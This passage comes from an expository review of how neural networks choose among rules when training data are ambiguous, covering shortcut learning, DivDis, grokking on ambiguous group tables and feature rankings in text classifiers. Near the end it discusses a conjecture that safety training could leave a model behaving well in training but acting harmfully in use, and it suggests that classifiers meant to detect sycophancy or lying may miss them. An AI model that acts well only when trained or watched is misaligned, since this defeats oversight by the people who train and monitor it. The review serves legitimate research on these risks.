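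Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits with a colour that partly predicted the label. They estimated L from the extra errors a network makes while learning a cue, so a cue that needs few examples counts as simple. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using the colour to using the digit's shape. The researchers also added watermarks that were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit did. With enough data, networks used the watermarks instead of the digit, so more data can also make a network less reliable. Across all settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

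On a diagonal dataset, colour and shape both predict every label, so D is zero for both and the switch never occurs. Wolnitza and Dellen's wrong scatters instead raised D for the easy cue, which encouraged the network to learn the symbols.

### The neural tangent kernel

Another explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on picture x′ changes the network's output for picture x. In an extremely wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training, so researchers can calculate what the network will learn.

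Consider a red square with the target +1 and a blue circle with the target −1. Let each have a kernel value of a with itself and b with the other. The test picture, a red circle, has a kernel value of s with the red square and c with the blue circle. If the network starts with an output of zero and trains on squared error, its final output for the red circle is

(s − c) / (a − b)

Since a is greater than b, the sign depends only on s and c. The network follows colour if a training step on the red square affects the output for the red circle more than a step on the blue circle does, and shape if the step on the blue circle has the larger effect. Both rules fit the labels, so the network's measure of similarity determines which one it follows.

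With many pictures, the kernel divides what the network has to learn into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. After training for a time t at learning rate η, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error in that pattern remains. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network will have learned only 26% of the slower pattern by the time it has learned 95% of the faster one.

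In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied training data in which most examples contain a spurious cue. They proved that in linear networks, which have no activation function, such cues correspond to large eigenvalues, so the networks learn them first. The cues also keep a larger influence on the output after training, because examples within each group vary.

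They then tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blonde hair. They measured the "availability" of each set of labels, meaning how closely it matched the patterns the kernel learns fastest. Shortcut labels were more available than the true labels on both datasets. The researchers had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the network was expected to follow them, but the measurements show that these labels were also easier for the kernel to learn.

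This theory does not fully explain WCST-ML. Under the theory, the shortcut has an advantage in Waterbirds because 95% of the training birds appear in front of their usual background. In a diagonal dataset, colour and shape assign the same label to every training picture, so their availability is identical on those pictures, and a difference can be seen only on off-diagonal ones.

Lim and colleagues added a patch to handwritten digits as a spurious cue and found that enlarging it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made it more available. Colour might have a similar advantage on DSprites because it affects every pixel of the shape, but they did not test this.

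### If the data contain no right answer

None of these explanations of what networks do makes colour the wrong choice. A designer who wants a colour classifier would produce exactly the same diagonal training set as one who wants a shape classifier. As Lee and colleagues point out, such data give no reason to prefer either rule.

Whatever the learning method, no network can average more than 66.7% across the colour and shape tasks. With three colours and three shapes, an answer can match at most one cue in each of the six combinations where colour and shape disagree. A network that always follows colour reaches the maximum, scoring 100% on the colour task and 33.3% on the shape task. If the two tasks are equally likely to be the intended one, no policy does better on average than always following colour.

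A network's consistent preference for colour or ethnicity matters to developers who want it to follow a different rule, such as classifying faces by age. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that people must intervene to keep the network from using the easiest cue.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee and colleagues train a network to keep several rules rather than settle on one, then ask a person to choose among them. Their method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), gives the network two or more output heads. The heads share most of the network, but each makes its own prediction.

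The method needs two sets of pictures. The labelled set can be fully ambiguous, with only cows on grass and camels on sand, for instance. The unlabelled set must include other combinations, such as cows on sand. Training minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the answer from head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

- L_xent is the ordinary classification loss. It makes every head fit the labelled pictures.
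- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures. It is zero when the answers are independent.
- L_reg keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled picture the same answer.

Making the heads disagree as often as possible can produce a head that always gives the opposite answer to a colour head, and such a head is still using colour. Making the heads independent avoids this. If red squares, blue circles, red circles and blue squares are equally common in the unlabelled set, a colour head and a shape head agree on half the pictures. Their mutual information is zero, compared with one bit for two colour heads.

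After training, the method finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head whose predictions match the most labels.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture shows a bird on its usual background. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Using extra labels to choose between the separate networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, so labels help little if no candidate has learned the intended rule. On MNIST-CIFAR, with the photograph as the intended cue, DivDis exceeded 75%, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

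These results are consistent with the argument that ambiguous data have no right answer, because DivDis uses information that those data lack. The unlabelled pictures show that the cues can disagree, and the extra labels show which cue the person wants.

The composition of the unlabelled set strongly affects accuracy. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which, unlike DivDis, pushes models towards complete disagreement. DivDis worked best when the spurious cue matched the true label in half the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT worked best when the cue never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mixture moved away from a method's best one.

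For example, if the unlabelled set contains only red circles and blue squares, a colour head and a shape head always disagree. This is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis penalises the pair because each head's answer perfectly predicts the other's. Neither method can separate the two rules if the set contains only red squares and blue circles.

Benoit and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by up to 20 points when they replaced the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best. Learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. A method for finding different rules still depends on which rules the network learns easily.

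In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tries to make networks learn more features without such assumptions about the task. The method trains networks in repeated rounds. On MNIST-CIFAR, probes detected more information about the photographs in networks from later rounds than in networks from early rounds, but probe results alone do not show that the networks used the photographs to answer. For language models, several ways of encouraging diversity did no better on unfamiliar text than ordinary groups of separately trained models.

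### Generating the missing combinations

Unlabelled pictures with the right mixture of cues can be hard to collect. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, generated them with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures step by step. They trained the model only on the diagonal pictures from WCST-ML, but it produced new combinations of cues, including shapes in colours that those shapes never had in training.

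The length of training matters. Early on, the diffusion model's pictures are too poor to resemble the data. Later they become recognisable and some show new combinations, but if training continues for too long, the model mostly reproduces the combinations in its training data. The researchers measured this on DSprites with a classifier trained on every combination. Someone with only diagonal data could not train such a classifier and would need another way to decide when to stop.

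In a later version of the work, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), the researchers trained groups of 100 networks to fit the diagonal labels while giving different answers from one another on the extra pictures. They counted a network as using a cue if its accuracy was higher for that cue than for any other. The table compares two of the five methods they used to encourage different answers. "Accuracy" is the average on new diagonal pictures.

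| Extra pictures | What training rewards | Networks using colour | Accuracy on shapes | Networks using ethnicity | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct labels only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Real | Independent answers | 86% | 81.8% | 94% | 85.9% |
| Generated | Independent answers | 94% | 91.6% | 98% | 82.6% |
| Real | Answers far from the group's average | 91% | 81.3% | 62% | 84.7% |
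| Generated | Answers far from the group's average | 89% | 78.4% | 77% | 81.6% |

The generated pictures had a similar effect to real ones on DSprites, but a smaller effect on the faces. The paper's claim that they are enough to remove dependence on shortcut cues is too strong, since most networks still used colour or ethnicity. The networks also became less accurate on the kind of picture they had trained on, where every cue gives the right answer, so some of the apparent variety may come from networks that learned no cue well.

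A group can still be useful if only a few of its networks follow the wanted rule, because a person can use a few labels to select one of them, as in DivDis. But with each of the five methods, at most 2 of the 100 networks trained with generated pictures used orientation, and with three of the methods none did. If orientation were the intended rule, there would often be no suitable network to select.

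## Operation tables that fit two different rules

In the card-sorting test, which uses coloured shapes, networks relied mainly on colour, one of the cues the designers had built in. When the training data instead fit either of two mathematical operations, most networks learned neither operation.

For the numbers 0 to 3, addition modulo 4 and bitwise XOR give the same result on 12 of the 16 pairs and differ only when both numbers are odd. Addition modulo 4 adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 4, so 3 and 3 give 2. Bitwise XOR writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever the digits differ, so 3 and 3 give 0. Where the results differ, the table shows the sum first and the XOR second.

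| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

The 12 shared pairs give a network trained on them no information about the other four cells. Each of those cells could hold any of four numbers, so 4⁴ = 256 complete tables fit the training data, only two of which are the intended operations.

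Both operations make the four numbers a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Every element therefore appears exactly once in each row and column of a group's table. Only the two intended tables meet this condition here, but the training does not enforce it.

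### Grokking

Networks trained on part of a group's operation table often memorize that part quickly but get the remaining entries wrong for a long time, then abruptly start getting them right. This delayed generalization is called grokking, after the paper that first reported it, *Grokking* (2022).

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer to combine elements of S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. The training set was a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs. All twenty runs had memorized the training pairs by step 390, but the median run took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

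*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. A memorizing solution forms quickly but needs larger parameters as the training set grows. A general solution forms slowly but produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so it eventually replaces the memorizing one.

*Grokking* reports that networks trained on 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorized their training examples but did not generalize. A failure to generalize therefore does not by itself show that the training set was ambiguous. S₅ is a better test case because a random 40% of its table is known to be enough for networks to generalize.

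The random choice of pairs matters. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the solutions that fit the known cells with the smallest parameters. For commutative groups, in which the order of the two elements makes no difference, they proved that any fixed share of randomly chosen cells is enough for all these solutions to approach perfect accuracy as the table grows. The overlap between two operations leaves out every pair on which they differ, so it is not a random sample and this result does not cover it.

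### Training on the overlap

In the experiment on ambiguous groups, the researchers paired S₅ with another group of 120 elements, A₅×Z/2Z. A₅ contains the 60 even reorderings, those that an even number of swaps can produce. An element of either group can be written as (h, k), where h is an even reordering and k is 0 or 1. In S₅, k = 1 means an additional swap of two particular objects. The groups combine elements as follows, with the values of k added modulo 2:

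- A₅×Z/2Z: (h₁, k₁)(h₂, k₂) = (h₁h₂, k₁ + k₂)
- S₅: (h₁, k₁)(h₂, k₂) = (h₁h₂′, k₁ + k₂)

Here h₂′ equals h₂ if k₁ = 0. If k₁ = 1, h₂′ is h₂ with the two particular objects swapped in its description. The operations therefore agree on all 7,200 pairs with k₁ = 0 and on the 720 pairs with k₁ = 1 where the swap leaves h₂ unchanged. Together these pairs make up 55% of the table.

The researchers trained 100 networks on all 7,920 shared pairs, changing only the random initial parameters. About 4% learned S₅, about 6% learned A₅×Z/2Z, and about 90% learned neither. A random 40% of all pairs is normally enough, and these networks had more, so a shortage of data does not explain the failures.

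A larger experiment used S₄, the group of 24 reorderings of four objects, and A₄×Z/2Z, whose operation tables agree on 336 of 576 pairs. Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned S₄, 0.5% learned A₄×Z/2Z and 93% learned neither. This is a clear preference for S₄, with roughly 650 networks against 50. The first experiment shows no reliable preference because it compares only about four networks with about six.

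Single runs are even less reliable. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a tiny language model on modular arithmetic and changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers. This reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 runs but had no detectable effect on the overall success rate.

Networks trained on a random 60% of the shared pairs always got the remaining shared pairs right too, so they had learned something general about the region where the operations agree. The 90% should therefore not be assumed to have merely memorized their training data. This can't be tested in networks trained on the whole overlap, because no unseen shared pairs remain.

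On the disputed pairs, the networks that learned neither operation gave varied answers that were generally not a simple mixture of the two operations' answers. These networks may still have learned part of the answer. In some of the tables that Gu and colleagues tested, networks got a two-valued component of the label right more than 98% of the time but did no better than chance on the full label. S₅ and A₅×Z/2Z always give the same k, even on disputed pairs, so scoring k separately would show whether networks had learned this shared component.

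Some networks might have learned one of the two operations with more training. In the S₄ experiment, many of the networks that had learned neither were still changing their answers on unseen pairs between epochs 2,500 and 3,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Others had settled on answers that matched neither group.

### Do networks choose the simpler operation?

Results on one pair of groups seem to show a bias toward simplicity. Each element combines a number from 0 to 47 with a bit. The first operation adds the numbers modulo 48 and the bits modulo 2, and is commutative. The second does the same, but multiplies the second number by 25 before adding if the first bit is 1. Multiplying by 25 changes only odd numbers, by adding 24, so the operations agree on 75% of pairs of elements. The networks learned only the commutative operation.

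In another case, the researchers paired Z/100Z, which is addition modulo 100, with Z/50Z×Z/2Z. Both are commutative and they agree on 51% of pairs, but no network learned either. The researchers suspect this is because some answers appear much more often than others in the training set.

They also tried to predict the network's choice from the groups themselves. Any finite group breaks down into basic blocks, each of which represents the elements as matrices of a certain size d. They hypothesized that networks prefer the group with the smaller sum of dˢ over its blocks, for some s above 2. Commutative groups have the smallest possible sum because all their blocks have size 1.

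The hypothesis failed in limited tests, and the S₄ experiment is a counterexample. S₄ has blocks of sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while A₄×Z/2Z has six of size 1 and two of size 3. The sums are 2 + 2ˢ + 2 × 3ˢ for S₄ and 6 + 2 × 3ˢ for A₄×Z/2Z, so A₄×Z/2Z counts as simpler for every s above 2, yet the networks chose S₄ thirteen times as often.

The researchers then measured the simplicity of the trained networks. One measure was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Consider all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. In the simplest case, their volume V shrinks with ε as

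V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. If λ = 1, halving ε halves the volume. If λ = ¼, 84% of it remains. A low LLC therefore means that many nearby settings work almost as well, which connects it to the idea from the card-sorting test that simple rules occupy more of parameter space. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain that, among solutions with similar training loss, the theory favours the one with the lower LLC.

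The other candidate was efficiency as Varma and colleagues describe it, so the researchers recorded training loss and the overall size of the parameters. Networks that learned S₄ tended to have low values on all three measures. Those that learned A₄×Z/2Z had higher loss and LLC, though both were still lower than is typical for networks that learned neither operation. But many networks that learned neither also had low loss and a low LLC, so we cannot conclude from a low value that a network learned either operation.

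The results can't show whether efficiency or the LLC matters more, because loss and the LLC were highly correlated. Testing the LLC separately requires networks with similar losses but different LLCs. The researchers had no good explanation for the correlation, but suspect it is specific to networks with one hidden layer trained on groups. They also took these measurements after training, so the values describe the solution a network reached and don't show that anyone could have predicted it.

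### When the outcome becomes fixed

Training involved no randomness after the initial parameters were set, so those parameters determined which operation a network learned. To find out when this outcome became stable, the researchers made small random changes to the parameters at different points in training and let training continue. Early changes could alter the outcome, but it became resistant to them well before it was visible in the network's answers on disputed pairs.

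One network that eventually learned S₅ briefly moved towards A₅×Z/2Z around epoch 600, and it was more sensitive to changes at that time.

Networks trained on ordinary data are also sensitive to small changes early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single parameter at that stage can lead to a different solution, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. These solutions can perform equally well, whereas solutions learned from ambiguous data may give different answers to the inputs on which the rules disagree.

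### Scores that allow only two answers

If these networks were scored on the whole table by the S₅ labels, a network that had learned A₅×Z/2Z would score 55%, but so would one that was right on the shared pairs and matched neither operation on the rest. Counting every network that failed to learn S₅ as having learned A₅×Z/2Z would put the share that learned A₅×Z/2Z at about 96% instead of 6%.

Leaving out the failures is also misleading. In the larger experiment, 93% of the networks that learned an operation learned S₄, but they were only 6.5% of all the networks. Designers should therefore report how many models match neither rule on the disputed inputs.

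This is harder when there are only two labels, as with the red circle, because every answer then matches one rule or the other. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. The training data fit two rules. Under the first rule, a string is true if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses. Under the second, the parentheses must also be properly nested. A string such as "())(" is true under the first rule and false under the second.

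Most of the models followed one of these rules, but a small group labelled test strings "true" if they began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. On a test set where every string has equal counts and bad nesting, this third rule produces a middling score that could be mistaken for a mixture of the two intended rules. Li and colleagues found it by comparing the models' answers to individual strings. The models did not use it on ordinary strings, where it would often have given the wrong label.

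Results can also depend on when a model is tested. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models on sentences that fit two grammar rules, using 50 random seeds. All the models were perfect on ambiguous sentences. On sentences that separated the rules, accuracy settled at 0% or 100% in some runs and kept fluctuating during training in others. A single test could make a fluctuating model appear to have adopted a rule.

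### What such a small network can show

The researchers conjecture that the same kind of ambiguity could undermine the safety training of language models. Safety training usually involves far less data than the training that precedes it, so they think it may leave more behaviours open. A model might then behave well in every training situation but have learned a harmful behaviour that appears only in use. The experiment does not test this, because it includes neither language models nor safety training.

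The researchers also cite informal arguments that harmful solutions may be far more likely because there are more of them. But their results show that the number of possible solutions poorly predicts what networks learn. In the S₄ experiment, 24²⁴⁰ tables fit the training pairs. If networks chose among these at random, almost none would learn S₄, yet 6.5% did.

A one-hidden-layer network is small enough to train 10,000 times and test on every possible input. The results are therefore good evidence that ambiguous data can lead to neither intended rule and that the initial parameters can affect the outcome, but poor evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Each group element is a separate input with no visible properties, so the network has no easily learned feature comparable to colour. Language models also start safety training from parameters shaped by earlier training, and Kwok and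 colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones.

*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) notes that researchers have given different explanations of how even these small networks compute group operations.

A further test is closer to the situation in the conjecture. The researchers first trained networks on random pairs from S₅ until they had learned the S₅ operation, then continued training on only the pairs shared with A₅×Z/2Z. About 7% of the networks partly lost the S₅ operation while remaining perfect on the shared pairs, and a few of these later recovered it. When the researchers swapped the two groups, 8% lost the A₅×Z/2Z operation.

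## Text classifiers trained on two features that always occur together

Unlike the elements of an operation table, sentences have many visible properties, such as subject, tone and length, which language-model researchers usually call features. A language model has already learned a great deal about them before it receives any ambiguous examples.

### AmbiBench

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built AmbiBench, a set of six classification tasks in three pairs. In the first pair, the label depends on whether the subject is a human or an animal in one task, and on whether the location is indoors or outdoors in the other. Suppose "The hawk is in the canyon" has the label X and "The director is in the museum" has the label Y. Then "The hiker is in the meadow" is X by location and Y by subject. The second pair uses religious leaders and pronoun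 gender, and the third uses proper nouns and negation.

People and models received the labelled sentences as part of the question. For a model, this is in-context learning, because its parameters do not change. Clear instructions named the feature, while vague ones replaced its name with "[category withheld]".

With a vague instruction and two examples, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected when nothing identifies the task. However, people scored 100% on negation. Someone who always follows negation would get every question wrong when proper nouns were the intended feature, so this score shows a preference rather than an ability. It also comes from only about eight people, who answered one question each. With a clear instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came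 close, and the other models did poorly.

In a second test, the two features varied independently over 20 examples. Each example after the first has an even chance of separating the two rules, so five examples are enough to tell them apart 15 times out of 16. The human-feedback models did better than people here but worse than an ideal learner.

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned davinci, a model without human-feedback training, on 272 ambiguous prompts from four tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. The model had apparently learned from the ambiguous prompts to look for examples that separate two rules, a skill that ordinary training data may not teach.

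The ambiguity can also arise by accident. In one example, a user asks text-davinci-002 for commands to create online storage, and both sample commands happen to pair a Japanese name with a data centre in Japan. When given a new person's name, the model sometimes changed the location, and did so much more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One additional example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem.

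These models are now several generations old, and newer ones can work out a task from a few clear examples among many ambiguous ones. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), the small model Gemma-2 2B was right 95% of the time although seven of its ten examples were ambiguous. But two Qwen models in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) answered the same test questions less accurately after ambiguous examples of a relation, such as that between a company and its founder, than after examples that identified the relation. The gap generally grew with the number of examples.

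Noticing that a task is ambiguous is a separate problem. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, asked models whether prompts were ambiguous, using AmbiBench for one of their eight categories. ChatGPT was right on only 38% of these prompts, mostly because it judged ambiguous ones to be clear. According to *CLAIM* (2026), newer general-purpose models, including those trained to reason, still perform unevenly across CLAMBER and two other benchmarks. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models often recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask what the user meant. (*AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, is unrelated.)

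### Spanish code against English prose

AmbiBench has three pairs of features, too few to show which kinds of features models rely on most. In 2026, researchers tested 37 features against one another. They used the card-sorting test's diagonal design, which leaves half of the combinations out of training.

In the main example, passages of code in Spanish are labelled X and passages of prose in English are labelled Y. A classifier can separate them by language or by whether they contain code. The test uses Spanish prose and English code, for which the two rules give different labels. A fine-tuned language model classified these passages by language.

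Some of the 37 features concern style, such as hedging and the passive voice, or structure, such as whether a passage tells a story. Others concern content, such as medical subjects, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). A program can add the rest, such as an emoji, all capitals, or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build all four combinations for 663 of them. They trained on each of these pairs twice, reversing the pairing the second time so that, for example, English code had one label and Spanish prose the other. This gave 1,326 contests.

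Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so the topic did not reveal the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each passage for each feature separately. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with probing as ways to make a classifier. Fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters until it answers X or Y correctly. A probe leaves the model unchanged and classifies passages from the model's internal numbers, or activations. The main probe used the average activations over the whole passage.

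### The feature difference

On a test passage, the two features always suggest opposite answers. If the classifier gives probability p to the answer that feature A suggests, the log-odds in favour of A are

ln(p / (1 − p))

The feature difference D(A, B) is the average of the log-odds, in nats, over the two groups of test passages. It is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. Suppose the classifier gives the language answer a probability of 0.98 on Spanish prose and 0.90 on English code. The log-odds are 3.9 and 2.2, so the feature difference is about 3.0 nats in favour of language.

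Averaging the two groups removes the effect of any general preference for one letter. If a classifier favours X, its result shifts towards labelling by language on Spanish prose and away from it by the same number of nats on English code.

### Predicting the winner

The researchers found that they could predict most feature differences by giving each feature a single number, its strength s:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

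Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the result. The researchers chose the strengths that gave the smallest total squared error over all pairs.

As an invented example, suppose language has a strength of 12, code 7 and lying −3. The predicted difference between language and code is 12 − 7 = 5 nats, so the classifier should follow language, with odds of about 148 to 1. Code should beat lying by 10 nats, and language should beat lying by 15. Adding the same amount to every strength would not change any prediction.

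To test the model, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the result for the omitted pair. R² is the share of the variation in feature differences that the predictions account for.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| R² on held-out pairs | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

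If the results were random, the last row would be about 50%. Passage length, topic and layout predicted the winner little or no better than chance, but a predictor based on word counts was right about 67% of the time.

This is good evidence that the preferences follow a consistent order. But each feature in a held-out pair also appeared in many other pairs, so the test shows only that the strengths predict the results of new pairings of known features. To make predictions about a new feature, someone would first have to measure its strength.

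The strengths also depend on the method used to measure them. The feature rankings from fine-tuning and the main probe agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

### Why probes fit the model so well

A short calculation explains the probe results. Suppose feature A shifts a passage's average activation by the vector a when it is present and by −a when it is absent, and feature B does the same with b. Measured from their midpoint, the two training classes then have average activations of a + b and −a − b. A simple probe scores a new passage by how far its activation lies along the direction between these averages, a + b.

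A test passage that has A but not B has the activation a − b. Its score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The terms that involve both features cancel, which leaves one number for A minus one for B, as in the strength model. The probe classifies by whichever feature changes the average activation more. If |a| = 3 and |b| = 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5 in favour of A. Real activations do not add exactly like this, but the measured strengths of the probed features closely followed the size of their activation changes.

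The activation change predicted fine-tuning less well. Planted strings and other inserted marks influenced fine-tuned models much more than their effect on the average activation suggested. Fine-tuning may make a model attend to a single informative word, while averaging over a passage dilutes that word's effect. Activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicted the fine-tuning strengths better, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

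### Lying and sycophancy are weak features

Language and leetspeak, which affect the whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

Developers who want to train a classifier to detect sycophancy might find only examples in which the user is looking for validation. The classifier might then learn to recognise users who want validation and miss sycophancy towards anyone else. The researchers offer this as a hypothetical case and did not find it in an existing monitor.

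Lying might have been a weak feature simply because the passages contained only one false claim. The researchers strengthened the losing feature where they could, for example by making every sentence false. In one such passage, clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. A classifier trained on emotional lies and unemotional true passages still labelled it by its flat tone. On average, strengthening the losing feature moved fine-tuned models 3.7 nats towards it and probes only 0.22. It reversed 58% of the nearly tied fine-tuning contests but did not reverse decisive ones.

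With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features were stronger in the larger Qwen3.6-27B than in the main model, especially harmfulness, but most still ranked near the bottom.

When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same letter. Such a model has a feature difference near zero, which could be mistaken for balanced use of both features.

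### Naming the intended feature

The labels in these contests do not identify which feature the designer wants the model to use, so the researchers specified it in a prompt. For instance, they instructed the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. They compared the result with that of a neutral prompt of the same form.

Naming a feature moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it in the large majority of cases, usually even when they had previously favoured the other feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. Some of the strongest features had less influence when named, perhaps because their influence had little room to increase.

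The instruction hardly changed the probes. It came before the passage, so it could have affected how the model processed the passage, but the activations for the passage stayed almost the same. A probe that reads those activations therefore gets almost no information about which feature the designer named.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested in-context learning to see which feature a model uses when two features predict every label. Their prompts each contained 16 examples from real text collections. In one prompt, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. Both GPT-3 models they tested were much more likely to label by sentiment than by alternatives such as length or punctuation.

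They then tried to steer the models from the collection's usual feature, such as sentiment, to the alternative. The table shows how often the models followed the alternative when the two features implied different labels. The main difference between the models is that text-davinci-002 had been trained to follow instructions.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
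| An instruction names the alternative | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels name it, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Each example includes an explanation | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples separate the features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction helped only the model trained to follow instructions, and its effect depended on the feature. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction to classify by genre (government documents or fiction) raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 70.7%. An instruction to use word overlap between the two sentences lowered its score from 39.2% to 35.4%.

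The last row of the table matters most for judging the models. In that row, half the examples separated the features, so eight of the 16 labels contradicted the usual feature, yet text-davinci-002 followed the supported rule only about half the time. The model failed to use evidence it had, and the ambiguity in the benchmark's design does not account for that failure.

### Reversing the pairing

Which feature a classifier learns can depend on which values of the two features occur together, so strength is not the whole explanation. In one case, fine-tuning produced a classifier for mood when the confident passages in the training set were happy and the hedged ones were sad, but a classifier for confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones were happy.

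The same thing happened with sycophancy and hedging, and with sycophancy and remarks in parentheses. Giving each feature a single strength cannot explain these cases, because the same feature would then win both ways. The reversals were more common when the model's activations for the two features were correlated, but some correlated pairs showed no large change. The researchers could not find the cause.

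Probes showed almost no reversals, which agrees with the calculation above. Reversing the pairing changes the probe's direction to a − b and the activation of a disputed passage to a + b. Their dot product is still |a|² − |b|², so the same feature wins. With a fine-tuned model, a developer may need to know which values of the two features go together, not just that the features always occur together.

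### How reliable is the ranking?

The main results come from one small model, but the researchers also checked the ranking in larger models and other model families. On a sample of 100 pairs, rankings from four other models correlated with the original at 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. In an earlier set of 21 features, the ranking also predicted behaviour. The researchers trained the model to write differently for the two classes, such as cheerfully for one and gloomily for the other. Whenever one feature was clearly stronger, the model's style followed that feature.

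When six features all predicted the label, probes and fine-tuning agreed only partly. Real text may contain dozens of such features, so a ranking built from pairs of features may not predict which one a model will use.

A more basic concern is that Claude, which wrote the passages, may express some features less consistently than others, which would make those features look weak. Sonnet's check confirms that a feature is present but does not ensure that all features are equally easy to recognise. The researchers matched the length of the test passages but not of the training passages. They also relied heavily on AI systems to run the experiments and did not review the code in detail.

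The write-up gives its overall account about an 80% chance of being right, but describes at least one wrong conclusion as more likely than not. Its greatest concern is how the passages were generated. The existence of a ranking has the best support, since it appears across models and methods, while there is less support for the exact position of a feature such as sycophancy.

### When the features sometimes come apart

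The researchers who ranked the 37 features also added exceptions to their training sets and labelled them by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of exceptions rather than their share of the training set.

They also tried adding a whole third combination. If code is the intended feature, for example, the training set then has Spanish code and English code labelled X, and English prose labelled Y. This moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. It gave the right result on the fourth combination, Spanish prose, in 69% of cases, but generally failed when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats. With the invented strengths used earlier, it would probably be enough to make a classifier use code rather than language, but not enough to make it use lying.

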